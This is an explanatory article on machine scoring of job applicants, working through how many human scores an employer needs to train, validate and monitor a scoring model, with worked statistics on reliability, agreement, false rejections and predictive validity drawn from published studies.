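# Machine scoring of job applicants with partial human scoring: how many human scores are needed to validate the model and oversee it

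## How does a selection process work when a model scores everyone and people score only some?

In machine scoring of job applicants, a statistical model scores every application, set of written answers or recorded interview, and the employer uses the scores to decide who reaches the next stage. Educators were using such models to mark essays before personnel psychologists took them up. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, dates the first study in the field's leading journals to 2016 and counts nearly 20 since. People still score some applicants, because the model has to learn from human judgment and someone has to check it. These human scores cost money, and how many an employer needs depends on how it will use them.

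Consider an invented employer with the following figures.

| Invented employer | |
|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 a year (200 a week for 50 weeks) |
| Applicants who advance | the top 2,000 |
| Scale for model scores and human scores | 1 to 5 |
| Standard deviation of human scores | 1.12 |
| Correlation between model scores and human scores | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation of the scoring gap | 0.8 |
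| Time for one human score | 20 minutes |
| Time to score everyone once | 3,333 hours |
| Time to score 5% (500 applicants) | 167 hours |

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. A correlation runs from −1 (an exact straight-line relation in which one score falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (an exact straight-line relation in which both rise together). The scoring gap is an applicant's human score minus the model score. Its standard deviation of 0.8 means that about two-thirds of human scores are within 0.8 points of the model's, if the gaps average zero. That figure follows from the two figures above it: 1.12 × √(1 − 0.70²) ≈ 0.8, provided the employer has calibrated the model to predict human scores as closely as a straight line allows.

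Two of the figures have real counterparts in *Initial Investigation Into Computer Scoring of Candidate Essays for Personnel Selection* (Campion, Campion and colleagues, 2016). Raters at a large federal government employer needed about 20 minutes per candidate, and a model's total scores correlated 0.70 with theirs.

### One application, from submission to cut-off

An applicant submits written answers. A rubric fixes in advance what each score requires. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives a language model a rubric in which a 3 goes to someone who handles familiar procedures accurately but needs a supervisor's guidance with new skills, and a 5 goes to someone who shows the competency accurately, consistently and independently.

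The model then produces a score, say 3.2, by a method that depends on the kind of model. The software that Campion and colleagues used extracted up to 5,000 recurring words and phrases from candidates' 200-word accounts of their accomplishments. A researcher merged the synonyms, and a regression weighted the groups of terms that predicted the raters' scores. When one candidate wrote about founding a student organisation at law school, the software registered categories such as "founding member", "vice president" and "funds" and produced a score of 9. The three raters' scores added up to 10. This procedure does not apply the rubric. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* explains that scoring systems typically weight whatever features best reproduce human scores. A large language model can instead be given the rubric in its prompt, though this does not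 guarantee that the score follows it.

Next, the employer sets a cut-off. It wants 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants but cannot wait until the end of the year to rank them, so it uses the model score that a fifth of earlier applicants exceeded. About 40 of each week's 200 applicants pass.

Carrying over a cut-off from when people scored everyone would be a mistake, because a model that predicts human scores imperfectly gives fewer very high and very low scores than people do. Campion and colleagues' rule of thumb is that model scores with a 0.60 correlation to human scores vary only about 60% as much. At the invented employer, model scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.78, compared with 1.12 for the raters' scores. A cut-off that 2,000 applicants cleared under human scoring would let through only about 1,150 under the model, assuming bell-shaped scores with the same average. Language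 models can narrow the range further. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, a 2026 audit of nine language models on behavioural interview questions, found that a 5-point scale had shrunk to about two effective categories.

The applicant's score of 3.2 falls below the cut-off, and in most cases that ends her application. But suppose the employer has drawn her for its audit sample, the applicants picked for human scoring to check the model. A trained rater reads her answers without seeing the 3.2 and gives them a 4. Her scoring gap is +0.8, and she may be a false rejection, meaning an applicant whom reliable human scoring would have put above the cut-off. One rater's score is not enough to confirm this, because raters make errors too.

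### Four uses of a human score

Human scores can train the model, validate it before use, monitor it in use, or decide an individual case. Massachusetts uses them for all four in its school tests, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. Trained scorers first mark thousands of essays to train the automated system, and the state then tests it on more human-scored essays. People score any essay the system cannot, and they check a percentage of responses throughout the scoring season.

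Of these uses, training has usually needed the most human scores. Campion and colleagues trained their model on 35,170 past candidates, and a researcher spent more than 200 hours on it, mostly on raising the correlation with raters from the low 0.50s to 0.60. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) contrasts two ways of using language models to score. Fine-tuning tends to be more accurate but needs large training sets (one standard essay collection holds 15,000), while prompting needs only a few scored examples. An employer that prompts a language model may therefore need almost no human scores for training, but it still needs as many as before to check how well the model scores.

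Validating a model requires human scores that were not used to train it, because a model can fit chance patterns in its training data. Campion and colleagues held back 6,259 candidates, and the correlation on the total score fell from 0.70 in the training sample to 0.68 in the held-out sample. The drop was small partly because the training sample was large. They also tested the model on two later waves of 2,300 and 2,198 applicants, where the correlations were 0.75 and 0.71. Later waves are a harder test, and they match how an employer uses a model, which is to score people who apply after it is built.

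Monitoring repeats the comparison for as long as the model stays in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, in which a person corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches aggregate results over days or weeks for problems such as drift or unequal treatment of groups. The two need different human scores, because a rater who corrects one applicant's score helps that applicant but learns almost nothing about how the model scored the other 9,999.

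One human score can sometimes serve two of these purposes. The rater's 4 in the audit could also keep the application from being rejected, if the employer has decided beforehand that audit scores count toward the decision. But scores that people gave only to doubtful cases are poor evidence about ordinary ones. A rater who has seen the model's score may also defer to it, so scores meant for validation or monitoring have to come from raters who haven't seen it.

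### The main layouts

At the employer that Campion and colleagues studied, three raters independently scored every candidate on six competencies, and the sum of their scores decided who moved on. The researchers worked out what would happen if the model replaced the third rater. Two people would still read every application, so the employer would save a third of the rating time, and the two human scores would limit the effect of any bad model score. The new totals correlated between 0.94 and 0.97 with the old ones, but the correlations were this high partly because two of the three scores in each total came from the same people as before.

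They also considered letting the model remove the bottom third of candidates and having people score the rest. Raters will probably notice if the model overrates someone, because they score that person's application themselves. But if it underrates someone and removes them, no rater sees the application, so the employer can learn about false rejections only by auditing some of the removed candidates.

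The invented employer goes further, using its model to score everyone and deciding by those scores. People score a random 5% of applicants, or ten a week, which takes 167 hours a year instead of the 3,333 needed to score everyone. These human scores change few outcomes directly. The employer collects them to learn about the applicants nobody read.

A fourth layout passes borderline or unusual cases to people. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested several versions with three possible outcomes: advance, do not advance, or defer. In the simplest, a language model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria. An answer advanced if its average was 3 or more, did not advance if it was 1.5 or less, and was deferred if it fell in between. This rule deferred 62 of 216 test answers, which an employer would hand to a person. A more elaborate version deferred 32. It sorted the evidence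 for each criterion into positive, negative and insufficient, checked that any passage the model quoted occurred in the answer, and required the same verdict on three differently worded versions of the answer.

The distinction between negative and insufficient evidence is useful in hiring, since an applicant who leaves something out has not shown that she lacks the skill. The wording check did less well, because ten of the eleven model decisions it held back had matched the reference judgment. A rule for spotting doubtful cases can therefore use human time on applicants the model had right. The answers in Alsayed's experiment were synthetic and the reference judgments came from AI-assisted annotation, so the experiment illustrates the layout but provides little evidence of its accuracy with real applicants.

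### Reliability, agreement and predictive validity

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between applicants rather than rater error. For a single rater at the federal employer, reliability averaged 0.61 on one competency and was 0.76 on the total of six. Averaging three raters' scores raised these to about 0.82 and 0.91 because independent errors partly cancel.

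If the invented employer's raters had a reliability of 0.76, their own errors would have a variance of about 0.30 (0.24 × 1.12²). The scoring gap has a total variance of 0.64, so rater error would account for nearly half of the disagreement between rater and model.

A model is reliable in a narrower sense if it gives the same answer the same score twice. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) ran three language models three times each over 996 student responses and found reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.977 for a single run. But the *Scale Collapse* audit found repeat scoring of interview answers unreliable, so an employer should not assume that a model is consistent. Consistency is also not enough, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

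Agreement is how closely model scores follow human scores. Campion and colleagues concluded that their model was as reliable as a single rater, because its correlation with the raters on each competency averaged 0.64 and single raters had a reliability of 0.61. This comparison makes the model look better than it is, because the 0.64 is a correlation with the sum of three raters, which contains much less error than one rater's score. By the usual formula, one more human of the same quality would correlate about 0.71 with that sum (√(0.61 × 0.82)). On the total score, the extra human would correlate about 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the model. The model was therefore fairly close to an extra rater on single competencies but clearly worse on the total score.

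A correlation can also miss a gap between the model's average score and the raters'. In the first of the two later hiring waves, the model's total scores averaged 53.12 and the raters' 56.86, on a scale from 18 to 90, yet the correlation was 0.75, higher than before. With a fixed cut-off, a difference of nearly four points would have failed applicants whom the raters would have passed, so an employer has to check the average gap as well. Neither measure tests the raters' own accuracy, and raters who make the same errors can still agree with each other. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* notes that agreement statistics cannot establish how much inaccuracy raters introduce, or of what type.

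Predictive validity, the correlation between scores at selection and later performance in the job, is what the employer actually cares about. Campion's review, which is favourable to machine scoring, puts it at about 0.20 for the models in published studies, or 0.40 after statistical correction, much the same as for tests of mental ability. (Such corrections typically allow for error in supervisors' ratings and for the fact that only people who got the job have any performance to rate.)

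Agreement with raters does not establish predictive validity. Suppose human scores correlate 0.20 with job performance and model scores correlate 0.70 with human scores. If the model picks up only what the raters pick up, its correlation with performance will be 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. But the part of its scores that raters do not share might also correlate with performance, positively or negatively. The model's correlation with performance could therefore mathematically be anywhere from −0.56 to 0.84.

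Model scores can predict later selection results better than human scores do. At the federal employer, candidates who passed went on to group exercises and a structured interview, where their results correlated 0.25 with the model scores and 0.13 with the rater scores. A plausible reason is that a model fitted to 35,000 rated candidates averages out the quirks of individual raters. However, these correlations don't show how well either score predicts job performance. Campion also notes that a model trained on past ratings or hiring decisions depends on those having been valid. Job performance data would test the scores directly, but they arrive months or years later and only for the people hired, so much of the checking relies on human scores.

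### Sampling error, confidence intervals and power

An employer that scores 500 applicants by hand will get a slightly different average scoring gap than it would with another 500. This chance variation is called sampling error. It shrinks with the square root of the number scored, so halving it takes four times as many human scores. Campion and colleagues saw it when they tested untrained scoring models built on small samples. The correlations between model and raters had a standard deviation of 0.13 across ten random samples of 50 answers, and 0.03 with samples of 500.

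A confidence interval expresses sampling error as a range. Employers usually use the 95% interval, which comes from a procedure that captures the true value 95 times in 100. For the average scoring gap at the invented employer, it extends about 1.96 × 0.8/√n on either side of the result, where n is the number of human scores. That is about 0.07 points for a year's audit sample of 500, but half a point for a single week's ten scores. The width depends on the number of scores and hardly at all on the percentage of applicants scored, so 500 scores would be almost as informative about 100,000 applicants as about 10,000.

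Statistical power is the chance that a check will detect a fault of a given size when the fault exists. If the model starts scoring everyone 0.2 points too high, and the employer raises an alarm whenever the 95% interval excludes zero, the check would detect the fault about seven times in ten with 100 human scores, but only about one time in eight with the ten scores from a single week.

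## How much labour does machine scoring save, and how many decisions does it change?

Machine scoring saves rater hours but changes some decisions. Campion and colleagues carried out the first major field study of both effects, covering 41,429 people who had applied to the federal employer over six years. The raters had considered each person's application form and test results as well as the written accounts of accomplishments.

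### The saving at the federal employer

With three raters at 20 minutes each, every application took an hour of paid time. At $70 an hour and 7,000 to 9,000 candidates a year, scoring cost $490,000 to $630,000. Replacing one of the three raters with the model would save a third of that, or $163,000 to $210,000, plus $20,000 in rater training. The software cost $19,000, building the model cost about $40,000, and running it cost a couple of thousand dollars a year. On these figures, the employer would recover the upfront cost in three to four months.

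Most employers could not repeat this saving, because the calculation leaves out the cost of scoring the training data. The federal employer already had an archive of scored applications. Scoring the 35,170 applications used to train the model would cost about $2.5 million, at an hour each. Campion and colleagues say that an organisation starting from nothing would have to use human raters for a while before it saved anything, although their tests suggested that about 500 scored answers might be enough.

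Changing a question reduces the labour saved, because the 2016 model could not score answers to a new question until raters had scored a batch of them. Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, tested whether a newer kind of model could skip this step. The first of their six studies used 7,017 answers to seven questions, from applicants to more than 50 organisations. When the model was trained on answers to the same question, its scores correlated 0.75 on average with those of expert raters. When it was trained only on 800 answers to other questions in the same format, the average fell to 0.49, and the correlation for the worst question was 0.16. When 200 to 267 of the 800 answers came from the new question, the average rose to 0.65. A new question therefore still needs a few hundred human scores.

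Sometimes there is no existing labour to save. In another of the six studies, an employer asked applicants for management jobs three open-ended questions. Three raters needed about 250 hours to score 500 people. To score one month's applicants, the same raters would have had to work around the clock for three and a half months. No employer would pay for that, so the employer could either score the answers by machine or not ask open-ended questions.

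### The candidates who would have lost their place

Campion and colleagues calculated how using the model as third rater would have changed the federal employer's results if the top third of candidates passed. Of the 13,810 people who passed, 1,097 (7.9%) would have failed. Others would have taken their places, so roughly 2,200 people would have had a different result.

Letting the model remove the bottom third before anyone reads an application also saves a third of rater time. Of the 13,809 candidates it would have removed, the raters had put 3,473 in their middle third and 879, or 6.4% of that group, in their top third. The model would have removed 1,347 of the people who had actually passed, or 9.8%. This share is larger probably because pass marks varied between years or jobs, so some people passed with scores outside the top third of the six-year pool.

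Campion and colleagues call these percentages fairly small. They also give them as shares of all candidates, 2.1% and 3.3%, which makes the loss look smaller because most candidates would have failed under any method. For someone good enough to pass, the risk was between 6% and 10%, and probably slightly higher, because the model had been trained on 85% of the candidates in these counts. With the correlation of 0.68 it achieved on new candidates, the model would have removed about 7% of those whom raters scored in the top third.

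The researchers read 200 answers about leadership to find out what kinds of answer the model scored wrongly. They chose the 100 with model scores furthest above the raters' scores and the 100 with model scores furthest below. Some candidates with inflated scores had listed past jobs without showing any leadership. Others had used the right vocabulary to describe poor leadership, such as harshness towards team members or reliance on authority. Others had bragged, or had rambled without addressing the question.

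The answers that the model underrated matter more for false rejections. Many contained few of the terms that the model counted, perhaps because the candidate had an unusual story or described it in unusual words. In other cases the raters had probably given credit for test scores or education, which the researchers did not look at when they read the answers. The researchers gave no counts, so we can't tell from this exercise how many of the errors came from wording.

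The model used such information too, drawing on 154 numerical facts about each candidate, including test scores and years of experience. Predictions from the leadership answer alone correlated 0.54 with the raters' leadership scores, compared with about 0.65 for predictions from all the information. An employer whose model uses only written answers can therefore expect weaker agreement, and more changed decisions, than this study found.

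### Would another human have changed as many decisions?

Campion and colleagues reply that the raters, rather than the model, may have been wrong, and that replacing one human rater with another would also change decisions. They did not test this, but their reliability figures allow a check.

They are right about the layout that uses the model as third rater. Replacing the third rater with the model gave totals that correlated 0.94 to 0.97 with the old ones. Replacing the third rater with another human would have given correlations of about 0.94 on a single competency and 0.97 on all six together.

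Most of that agreement comes from the two unchanged raters, though. Dropping the third rater without adding the model would have saved the same amount of labour and given correlations of about 0.96 and 0.98. The model's contribution shows only when the totals are compared with perfectly reliable human scores. Those scores would correlate about 0.93 with the total of two raters, 0.94 with two raters plus the model, and 0.95 with three raters, so the model added roughly half of what the third rater did.

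The reply fails for removing the bottom third, because a single fresh rater would follow the three-rater total more closely than the model did (0.83 against 0.70). If scores are bell-shaped, that rater would have put about 2% of the top third into the bottom third, or some 300 people, compared with the model's 879. (The same assumption predicts 6.5% for the model, very close to the actual 6.4%.) Using a human rater for this step would save less time, however. If one rater read everything and the other two read only what was left, the employer would save two-ninths of its rater time instead of a third.

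Suppose the invented employer used to have one rater score all 10,000 applicants, with the federal raters' reliability of 0.76, and now relies on its model alone. By the same arithmetic, the model would reject about 870 of the 2,000 people whom that rater would advance. A second rater would reject about 780 of the same 2,000, because a single rating contains so much error.

Judged against perfectly reliable human scoring, which is a fairer standard, the model would make about 700 false rejections a year and a single rater about 570. Using the model would save about 3,170 hours of rater time but add some 140 false rejections and as many undeserved passes, which is roughly 23 hours saved for each extra false rejection. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how scarce good applicants are and on whether the human scores predict job performance any better than the model's.

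### How models compare with raters in later studies

As the previous section explained, a fair test of a model checks whether it correlates with the human scores as well as a new rater would. Two of the studies by Koenig and colleagues report enough data to repeat this test.

One of them scored emails that 3,152 managers and applicants for management jobs had written in an online assessment centre, a set of exercises that simulate a job. The other scored automatic transcripts of spoken answers from employees of a large technology company. Up to six psychologists from a pool of 40 had rated each person.

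| Scores | Reliability of one rater | Expected correlation of a fresh rater with the human scores | Correlation of the model with the human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campion and colleagues, total of six competencies | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Campion and colleagues, single competencies | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Koenig and colleagues, written exercises | 0.51 | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Koenig and colleagues, spoken answers | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.66 to 0.74 |

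The third column is calculated from the published reliabilities. For the spoken answers, it departs from the article's reliability of 0.91 to 0.94 for the averaged human scores. Those values would be right if all 40 psychologists had rated each person, but only five or six did, so the reliability would be about 0.57 to 0.71.

The models' correlations differ little from row to row, but the fresh rater's fall by half. Whether a model is "as good as a human rater" therefore depends largely on the rater. An employer with well-trained raters and a detailed rubric has more to lose by replacing them than one whose raters barely agree.

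Unreliable raters make a model perform worse, since it learns from their scores. In *Automatic scoring of speeded interpersonal assessment center exercises via machine learning*, Hickman, Herde and colleagues (2023) trained models on 18 three-minute role-plays by 96 business students. The models tended to agree better with the assessors on exercises where the assessors agreed better with each other.

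### Do the model's scores predict job performance?

If model scores predicted performance better than human scores, many of the changed decisions would be improvements, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In the assessment-centre study by Koenig and colleagues, supervisors rated the performance of 156 managers. The assessors' scores correlated with those ratings at 0.16 for coaching and 0.19 for influencing, and the best model's scores at 0.27 and 0.24. The model's scores were also more consistent when people repeated the exercises, on average 27 months later, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.54, compared with 0.34 and 0.30 for the assessors.

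That is the most favourable result for machine scoring in the article, but with 156 people each correlation with performance has a margin of error of about 0.15. The model's scores also depended heavily on length, correlating 0.74 with the number of words in an answer, compared with 0.50 for the assessors' scores. Some of this is legitimate, because thorough answers are longer, but an applicant who knew about it could exploit it by giving longer answers.

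Among 290 employees at the technology company, managers' ratings of performance correlated 0.13 with overall human scores and 0.12 with overall model scores. At the employer with the three open-ended questions, none of the model's scores had a statistically significant correlation with supervisors' ratings of 260 managers. The combined score that the employer chose to use correlated 0.07 with the overall rating. Even that may be an overestimate, because the employer had picked the two competencies in the score partly for their relationship with performance. The employer still gave the score a weight of about 10% in its hiring assessment, arguing that small gains add up over thousands of hires. Nobody had compared the raters' scores with performance there, so the weak correlations may be due to the questions or the ratings rather than the model.

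*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, reports a better figure for video interviews, an average correlation of 0.24 with job performance across samples from five organisations. The models scored only transcripts, and their scores correlated 0.66 with human ratings. However, scores for supposedly different competencies correlated 0.58 with each other, so the models may largely have measured one general impression. Hickman and colleagues found no loss of predictive validity when a model replaced one or more assessors, but their sample of 96 students was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

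Campion concludes in his 2025 review that there is enough evidence to support using machine learning in selection, and that it predicts performance at least as well as existing procedures. The first conclusion is defensible for models that an employer has tested on its own applicants, but the second is too strong. The studies he cites on predicting supervisors' ratings include the one that found no significant correlations. He also relies on the 2016 comparison between the model and a single rater, which comes from a study he co-wrote.

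Several of these studies have commercial ties. The video-interview study has five authors, four of whom work for HireVue, which sells such interviews. Koenig's co-authors include staff of Amazon and of the assessment companies Modern Hire and DDI. Hickman and colleagues obtained their data through a consultancy, and the 2016 study has four authors, one of whom worked for the consulting firm Campion Services. Such ties are hard to avoid because employers and vendors hold most of the data, but they give an employer another reason to check a vendor's figures against its own human scores.

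### Language models and close cases

The models in these studies learned from hundreds or thousands of scored answers. Prompting a large language model avoids most of that labour, but there is less evidence on how well it scores applicants. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested whether language models could pick the better-qualified candidate from artificial résumés. Most models scored above 0.95 on the study's measure of validity when the résumés differed most, but many fell below 0.90 when they differed least. Most models erred mainly by not choosing when one candidate was better.

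When thousands of people apply, many have similar qualifications and fall near the cut-off, so a model's accuracy on clear-cut pairs overstates how well it will sort these applicants. The tests included GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, and current models may do better. An employer would still have to measure performance near its own cut-off.

Using a second language model in place of a second rater may cost less, but the two models' errors may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models from the same company make similar errors when they rate résumés. Two such models can agree on a wrong score, so their agreement cannot replace a human check.

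### A randomised experiment with AI interviews

Unlike the studies so far, which only compared scores, *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) changed an actual hiring process. The recruitment company micro1, which employs two of the four authors and sells the AI interviewer they tested, advertised a junior developer job and received about 37,000 applications. The researchers randomly assigned 70% of the applicants to an interview of up to 45 minutes with a language model, and the rest to résumé screening. Recruiters then chose 35 finalists from each group. The final interviewers did not know which group a finalist came from.

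Of the finalists from the AI interviews, 54% passed, compared with 34% of the other finalists. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 12 and a 95% interval from about −3 to 43. The paper marks this difference as significant at the 5% level, but it is not significant by the usual two-sided test. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics raises the estimate to 26 points, which is significant by that test, but with only 70 people such adjustments can change the estimate considerably. The experiment also did not compare a machine with unaided humans, because an algorithm had scored the résumés in the comparison group.

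The researchers had no data on job performance, so they checked LinkedIn profiles five months later to see who had found new work. Finalists from the AI interviews were 17 percentage points more likely to have done so. The paper reports a standard error of 8 points for this difference, but for two groups of 35 with those rates it would be about 10, so the result is again not statistically significant.

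In a larger comparison, 23% of all applicants who had passed the AI interview found new jobs, compared with 18% of those with the top résumé score. But applicants who completed the AI interview and failed it found work at about the same rate as those who passed. About three-quarters of those invited never completed it, and they found work at a lower rate. Willingness to sit through a long interview may therefore explain much of the advantage, and the score little of it.

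Aka and colleagues estimate that the AI interview cut recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82, a saving of $4,300. They assume that the difference in pass rates is real, and their dollar figure excludes applicants' time. Nearly 5,600 applicants spent about 40 minutes each on the AI interview, or some 3,700 hours in all, which is more than 45 hours for every hour the recruiters saved.

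## How many human scores are needed before the model is used?

An employer that trains its own model should plan on roughly 500 human scores to train it and another 500 to validate it. A second rater should also score about 100 of the validation applicants. An employer that prompts a language model can skip most of the training scores but still needs all the validation scores. The training figure is less certain than the validation figure because it depends heavily on what the employer asks applicants.

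### Training a model from scored answers

Hickman, Liff and colleagues (2024) ran the most relevant experiment, reported in *Machine Learning Research Requires Smaller Sample Sizes than Previously Thought*. They trained models to score interviews, varying the number of training cases, the language-processing method and the reliability of the scores the models learned from. For most of the qualities scored, agreement and consistency on retesting improved little beyond 500 training cases. Two of the four authors work for HireVue, a vendor, but it has no obvious reason to understate how much data a model needs.

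Campion and colleagues had weaker evidence for their suggested minimum of 500. They built models of the leadership answers from samples of different sizes, using the software's default settings, then applied each model to ten random samples of the same size.

| Number of answers | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with raters in the answers used to build the model | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
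| Average correlation in the ten random samples | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation across the ten samples | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Most of the instability the researchers pointed to below 500, in the bottom row, is ordinary sampling error. For a correlation near zero, that error is about 0.14 with 50 answers (1/√50) and 0.04 with 500, so the bottom row would look much the same for any weak model. The middle row is more informative about training. Models built from 250 answers or fewer predicted almost nothing in the random samples.

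Even with 500 answers, a correlation of 0.18 is poor. Campion and colleagues estimated that a researcher's fine-tuning would raise it to about 0.51, because fine-tuning had roughly doubled the share of variation that the model explained in the full sample. However, they started from 0.36, the correlation in the sample used to build the model, and starting from 0.18 gives only about 0.25. With the software of 2016, 500 answers were probably too few for a good model, though they were enough for a stable one.

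The evidence from school tests is more detailed. Heilman and Madnani (2015), in *The Impact of Training Data on Automated Short Answer Scoring Performance*, trained simple models on answers to 44 questions at ETS, an American testing organisation. They measured agreement between model and human scores by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Average kappa was 0.60 with 100 training answers, 0.69 with 400 and 0.75 with 1,600. Each doubling of the number of training answers added 0.02 to 0.05.

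Agreement varied far more between questions than between sample sizes. With 400 training answers, kappa ranged from 0.47 on the worst question to 0.83 on the best. One question reached 0.78 with 100 answers, which is higher than the average across questions with 1,600. Heilman and Madnani also tried to predict agreement on new questions from sample size, answer length and similar facts, but the predictions had considerable error. An employer is therefore better off finding its own number. It can score 200 answers, train and test a model, and keep doubling the number of scored answers until the improvement no longer justifies the raters' time.

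An employer that asks several similar questions may need fewer human scores for each. Haberman and Sinharay (2008), in *Sample-Size Requirements for Automated Essay Scoring*, found that a model for one essay question needed several hundred essays, but that fewer than 100 per question may often be enough when one model scores a family of questions. They were considering feedback to students, where a wrong score does less harm than in hiring. For their video-interview models, Liff and colleagues used an average of 317 answers to each of about seven questions, or roughly 2,400 answers for a typical competency.

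### Language models that need no training examples

A model trained on human scores is at least fitted to agree with people, but a language model can score from the rubric alone. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* that a prompted language model has no explicit connection to human ratings unless someone fine-tunes it on them. They conclude that it needs more validity evidence than older scoring systems, including evidence that its scores are consistent.

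*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) supports this caution. It gave 22 language models a rubric and essays by American school students, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. None of the 18 open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) reached a weighted kappa of 0.70 on 1,000 essays. The best reached 0.60. Larger and newer models were not reliably better. GLM-5.3 scored 0.50, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored 0.60. An employer that switches to a newer version therefore can't rely on the old version's validation result.

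The models also did much better on some questions than on others. The median kappa was 0.38 for essays about driverless cars and 0.58 for essays about car-free cities. An employer that validates a model on one interview question therefore learns little about how well it will score answers to another.

A small number of human scores can correct some of these errors. Rangel and Davalos averaged the scores of the three best models, combined the average with the essay's length, and used human-scored essays to set the cutoff for each score level. In one run, all three models gave a 3 to a 610-word essay that a human had scored 5. Including length raised the result to 3.68, which fell in the band for a 4. This method brought kappa on the remaining essays to 0.72 with 25 human-scored essays and to 0.76 with 100, about the same as the agreement between two people.

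Employers should not count on such an easy fix. Most of the improvement came from essay length, which predicted the human scores better than any of the open-weight models did. An employer would have trouble justifying higher scores for longer answers, and without length, the corrected average of the three models reached only 0.62 with 100 human scores.

Choosing a prompt is also a form of training. Suppose an employer tests ten equally good prompts, each with a true correlation of 0.70, on the same 100 applicants. If the chance errors were independent, the best of the ten would show a correlation of about 0.78. The actual exaggeration would be smaller because all ten prompts score the same answers, but the employer should still choose the prompt on one batch of applicants and validate it on another.

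Validation makes up most of the cost of such a system. Rangel and Davalos measured the costs of open-weight models, which came to between $0.12 and $7.20 per 1,000 essays at list prices. Collecting 500 human scores costs about $11,700, at 20 minutes per score and the federal employer's rate of $70 an hour.

### How precise is the measured agreement?

The confidence interval for a correlation is lopsided, because a correlation cannot exceed 1 and an observed 0.70 has less room above it than below. The usual solution is the Fisher transformation, which converts the correlation r to a scale on which the error is nearly symmetrical:

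z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale the standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of applicants with both scores. A correlation of 0.70 becomes 0.867. With 100 applicants the standard error is 1/√97, or 0.102, so the 95% interval is 0.867 ± 1.96 × 0.102, which runs from 0.668 to 1.066. Converting the ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) gives a 95% interval for the correlation of 0.58 to 0.79.

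| Applicants with a human score | Rater time at 20 minutes each | 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 hours | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 33 hours | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 200 | 67 hours | 0.62 to 0.76 |
| 500 | 167 hours | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| 2,000 | 667 hours | 0.68 to 0.72 |

Most employers can reasonably stop at 500 human scores. The next 1,500 would take another 500 hours and narrow the interval by only two or three hundredths at each end. Stopping at 100 is riskier. If an employer accepts any model with an observed correlation of at least 0.70, a model whose true correlation is 0.65 would pass about 18% of the time with 100 human scores, but only 2% with 500.

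Showing that a model is clearly above a threshold takes more human scores. If the true correlation is 0.75, an employer needs about 700 human scores for an 80% chance that the whole confidence interval lies above 0.70.

A good result from a small validation sample can be nearly uninformative. Rangel and Davalos tested four of Anthropic's Claude models on only 50 essays. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, had a kappa of 0.75, slightly above the 0.745 between two human raters, but the interval for the model's kappa ran from 0.59 to 0.85. With an interval that wide, the model may agree with people better than they agree with each other, or it may be no better than the best open-weight models.

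Rangel and Davalos calculated that interval by bootstrapping: drawing thousands of random samples from the data, with replacement, and measuring how much the result varies among them. This method works for kappa and is safer than the Fisher formula when scores are far from bell-shaped. Both methods assume that the applicants scored by humans are a random sample of those the model will score, an assumption discussed in the next section.

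### The ceiling set by rater error

Even a perfect model would not correlate perfectly with human scores, because raters make errors that no model can predict. If those errors are random, then:

observed correlation = correlation with perfectly reliable scores × √reliability

A model's scores can therefore have a correlation of at most √0.60, or about 0.77, with those of a single rater whose reliability is 0.60. A model that reaches 0.70 against such a rater would correlate about 0.90 with perfectly reliable scores. Against a rater with a reliability of 0.76, the same 0.70 corresponds to only about 0.80, so a reported correlation is hard to interpret without the reliability of the human scores.

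A correlation above the ceiling is a warning sign. It may be due to chance, but it can also mean that the raters saw the model scores or that some validation applicants were in the training data.

The reliability figure has to come from raters who judged the same material. Liff and colleagues cite a review in which interviewers' ratings had a reliability of 0.74 when they sat on one panel but 0.44 when each held a separate interview. The lower figure includes differences between the interviews. If an employer used that figure to correct the agreement between human raters and a model that scores a recording, the model would look much better than it is.

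To measure reliability, an employer needs some applicants with two independent human scores. A hundred such applicants are enough to roughly correct the model's correlation for unreliability in the human scores. If the two raters correlate 0.76, the confidence interval is 0.66 to 0.83. An observed model correlation of 0.70 would then correspond to between 0.77 and 0.86 with perfectly reliable human scores. This range doesn't account for error in the 0.70.

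Beyond that, it is usually better for raters to score more applicants than to score the same applicants twice. At the invented employer, the scoring gap has a variance of 0.64, of which rater error accounts for about 0.30. A second rater halves the 0.30 but does not reduce the rest. With 500 ratings, scoring 500 applicants once measures the average gap to within 0.07 points, while scoring 250 applicants twice measures it to within 0.09.

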